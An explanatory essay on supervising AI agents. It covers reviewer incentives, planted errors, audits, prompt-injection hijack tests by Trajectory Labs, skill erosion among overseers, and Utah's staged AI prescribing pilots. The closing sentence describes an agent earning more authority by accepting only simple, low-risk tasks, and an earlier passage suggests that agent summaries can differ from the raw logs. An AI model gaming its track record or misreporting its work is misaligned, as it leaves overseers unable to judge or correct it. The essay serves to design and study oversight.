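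| AI's error rate | Bonus needed per correct item | Bonuses paid per error caught |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 | $100 |
| 1% | $100 | $10,000 |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

At a 1% error rate, catching one error takes $100 worth of effort, but the company must pay $10,000 in bonuses to motivate that effort. If an error costs $2,000, checking is worth the effort but not the bonuses, so the company won't pay for it. Bastani and Cachon conclude that such a company may rationally delay adopting the AI, let it work alone and accept the failures, or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps people alert.

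Yin and colleagues show that basing pay only on a random sample of checked items doesn't solve the problem. More complicated bonuses, such as a prize for a perfect month, might cost much less than those in the table. But any payment that depends only on accuracy still has to grow without limit as errors become rarer.

One objection is that people don't work only for bonuses. Many nurses and accountants check carefully because they consider it part of the job. Knowledge at Wharton argues that professional norms alone can't sustain attention when the AI rarely fails. The falling refusal rate in Anthropic's test is consistent with this, though the testers had no professional duty to the project.

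The model also assumes that pay never falls below zero. Without that assumption, an employer could punish missed errors instead of rewarding correct work, which would cost the employer little when errors are rare. But at an error rate of 0.1%, the punishment would have to be as bad for the reviewer as losing $1,000, and few companies can fine an employee that much. The threat of dismissal might be enough, if the employer eventually discovers the missed errors.

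Good escalation also weakens the paradox, because reviewers don't have to check everything. Suppose an agent gets 0.1% of its actions wrong, and the 5% it escalates include 90% of those errors. About 1.8% of the escalated actions are then wrong, and the necessary bonus falls from $1,000 to about $56. This agrees with Bastani and Cachon's advice to use AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so that people know where to look for errors.

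Yin and colleagues propose that the company plant wrong outputs in the reviewer's queue and pay a bonus for each one the reviewer corrects. If 5% of items are planted and the bonus is $20, the reviewer earns an average of $1 per item checked, however rarely the AI fails. At an error rate of 1%, the company pays about $100 in bonuses per real error caught instead of $10,000. In the queue above, about one item an hour would be planted.

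Reviewers must not be able to recognise the planted errors, and the company must make sure that none of them takes effect. Planted errors also only test whether reviewers catch the kinds of mistakes that someone thought of. A reviewer who finds every planted wrong price may still miss a bad renewal clause in a contract.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest using planted errors to decide when a reviewer needs a break, different work or more training. They warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge performance. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), changing participants' incentives improved the results they achieved with AI, but also increased their mental load and reduced the number of tasks they completed.

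### Auditing what agents did alone

Random audits of the work nobody escalated matter more for agents than for refunds, because there is no customer to complain. But the company has to sample whole tasks. In the warehouse example, an auditor who saw only the truck booking would find nothing wrong, because the mistake was in the order.

Counting actions can overstate the size of an audit. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions per task, and an auditor checks 300 actions from three tasks. If one misunderstanding can spoil a whole task, the auditor has in effect checked three cases and can't use 300 as the sample size in the rule of three.

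Security tests have the same problem. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic hired, tried to hijack agents by hiding malicious instructions in material the agents read. It tried 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode. If all the attempts were independent, that would rule out success rates above about 0.4%. If the ten attempts at one scenario usually end the same way, the limit is closer to 4%. Either limit applies only to attacks similar to those tested.

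Auditors need to look at what the agent did as well as its own summary. Mitchell and colleagues recommend comparing such summaries with the raw logs. For code, a company can run its own tests, although a program can pass them without doing what the customer wanted. Auditing business decisions may take as long as the original work, so a company can audit fewer of them.

Audits find mistakes late, and by then an agent may have built on them for weeks. Audits are best at showing which kinds of task need closer supervision. A company still needs to check expensive or irreversible actions before the agent takes them.

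### Keeping overseers in practice

People who oversee agents may do less and less of the underlying work themselves. According to figures cited by Singh and colleagues, AI generated about three-quarters of Google's new code in 2026, up from about half in late 2025, and engineers approved it. Reading code is a form of practice, but programmers who let an AI write everything learned less about the code than those who wrote it themselves.

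Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a system should occasionally give a person a task that an AI agent would have done more efficiently. They also suggest asking experts to explain their judgements or to list in advance how a plan might fail. The system would track what each beginner can do and assign tasks slightly beyond that level. AI agents would help at first, for example with a template, and do less as the beginner improved.

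The paper doesn't test these proposals, and "occasionally" may be far too little. *The Institutional Window* (2026) applies Singh and colleagues' formula to radiology and finds that radiologists would keep their skill only if they read more than nine in ten scans without relying on the AI. This figure assumes that only the AI's failures count as practice.

*The Institutional Window* also considers what happens if people learn something from checking correct work. If checking correct output teaches them half as much as dealing with a failure, the share of the work that people must keep falls from 98% to 54%, given the learning and erosion rates used earlier and an AI that fails 1% of the time. Nobody has measured how much people who oversee agents learn from checking correct work, which probably depends on whether they read the work or just approve it.

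Another objection is that if a person takes longer than an agent to do a task, everything that depends on it has to wait. A company could reduce this delay by having people work on copies of tasks that agents have already finished, which could also serve as an audit.

It is also unclear which skills overseers need. An engineer who approves an agent's plans may need to know how the system fits together more than how to write a sorting function from memory. A company that reserves only small, easy tasks for its staff could preserve the wrong skill, so practice should include some complete tasks, from planning to testing.

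Mitchell and colleagues argue that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent requires them to authorise actions in the middle of a plan they may not have followed. They therefore disagree with those who expect the problem to fade as users get used to agents, as happened with search engines. They recommend unaided practice and rotation, much as for service staff, but the evidence for both comes mostly from older kinds of automation.

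### Utah's staged prescribing pilot

A company that doesn't yet know how reliable an agent is can supervise it closely at first, then less as it proves reliable. Utah is trying this with medical prescriptions. In October 2026 it allowed an AI system from Nolla Health to prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit, in a one-year pilot limited to treatments applied to the skin (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*).

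*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. The last column, which is not from the article, uses the rule of three to show what each stage could establish if the doctors found no errors.

| Patients | What the doctor does | Highest plausible error rate if no errors are found |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription in advance | 3% |
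| 101st to 500th | Reviews every decision afterwards | 0.6% for all 500 |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the sample |

An error the doctor catches in the first stage never reaches the patient, but in the second the patient may already be using the wrong cream. That is probably tolerable with an acne cream but wouldn't be with a heart drug. In an earlier Utah pilot, an AI system from Doctronic can renew existing prescriptions for 192 drugs, which treat conditions such as high blood pressure and depression. Doctors were to review the first 250 patients' cases in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

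Longer review did not settle the argument about safety. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter raising concerns about the Doctronic pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

The staged design also depends on doctors staying attentive. A doctor who has approved 80 good prescriptions in a row may read the next one less carefully, so planting a few errors would be useful even in the first stage.

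A weekly sample can be slow to reveal a change. If the doctor checks 20 cases a week and a software update raises the error rate to 5%, the first week's sample has a 64% chance of including at least one error, and the first two weeks' samples together have an 87% chance. It would be safer to return to the first stage after any major update or addition to the list of drugs.

Prescriptions for acne suit this approach because the cases are separate, similar and limited to a short list of treatments. For a purchasing agent, a company would have to count each type of action separately. After 500 correct orders for printer paper, it would still know very little about how the agent would handle a five-year lease. A person might approve the first 100 orders from existing suppliers before they are placed and review the next 400 afterwards, while still approving every contract with a new supplier.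 Tomašev and colleagues similarly warn that when a system grants agents more authority as their record improves, an agent can build a good record by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks.
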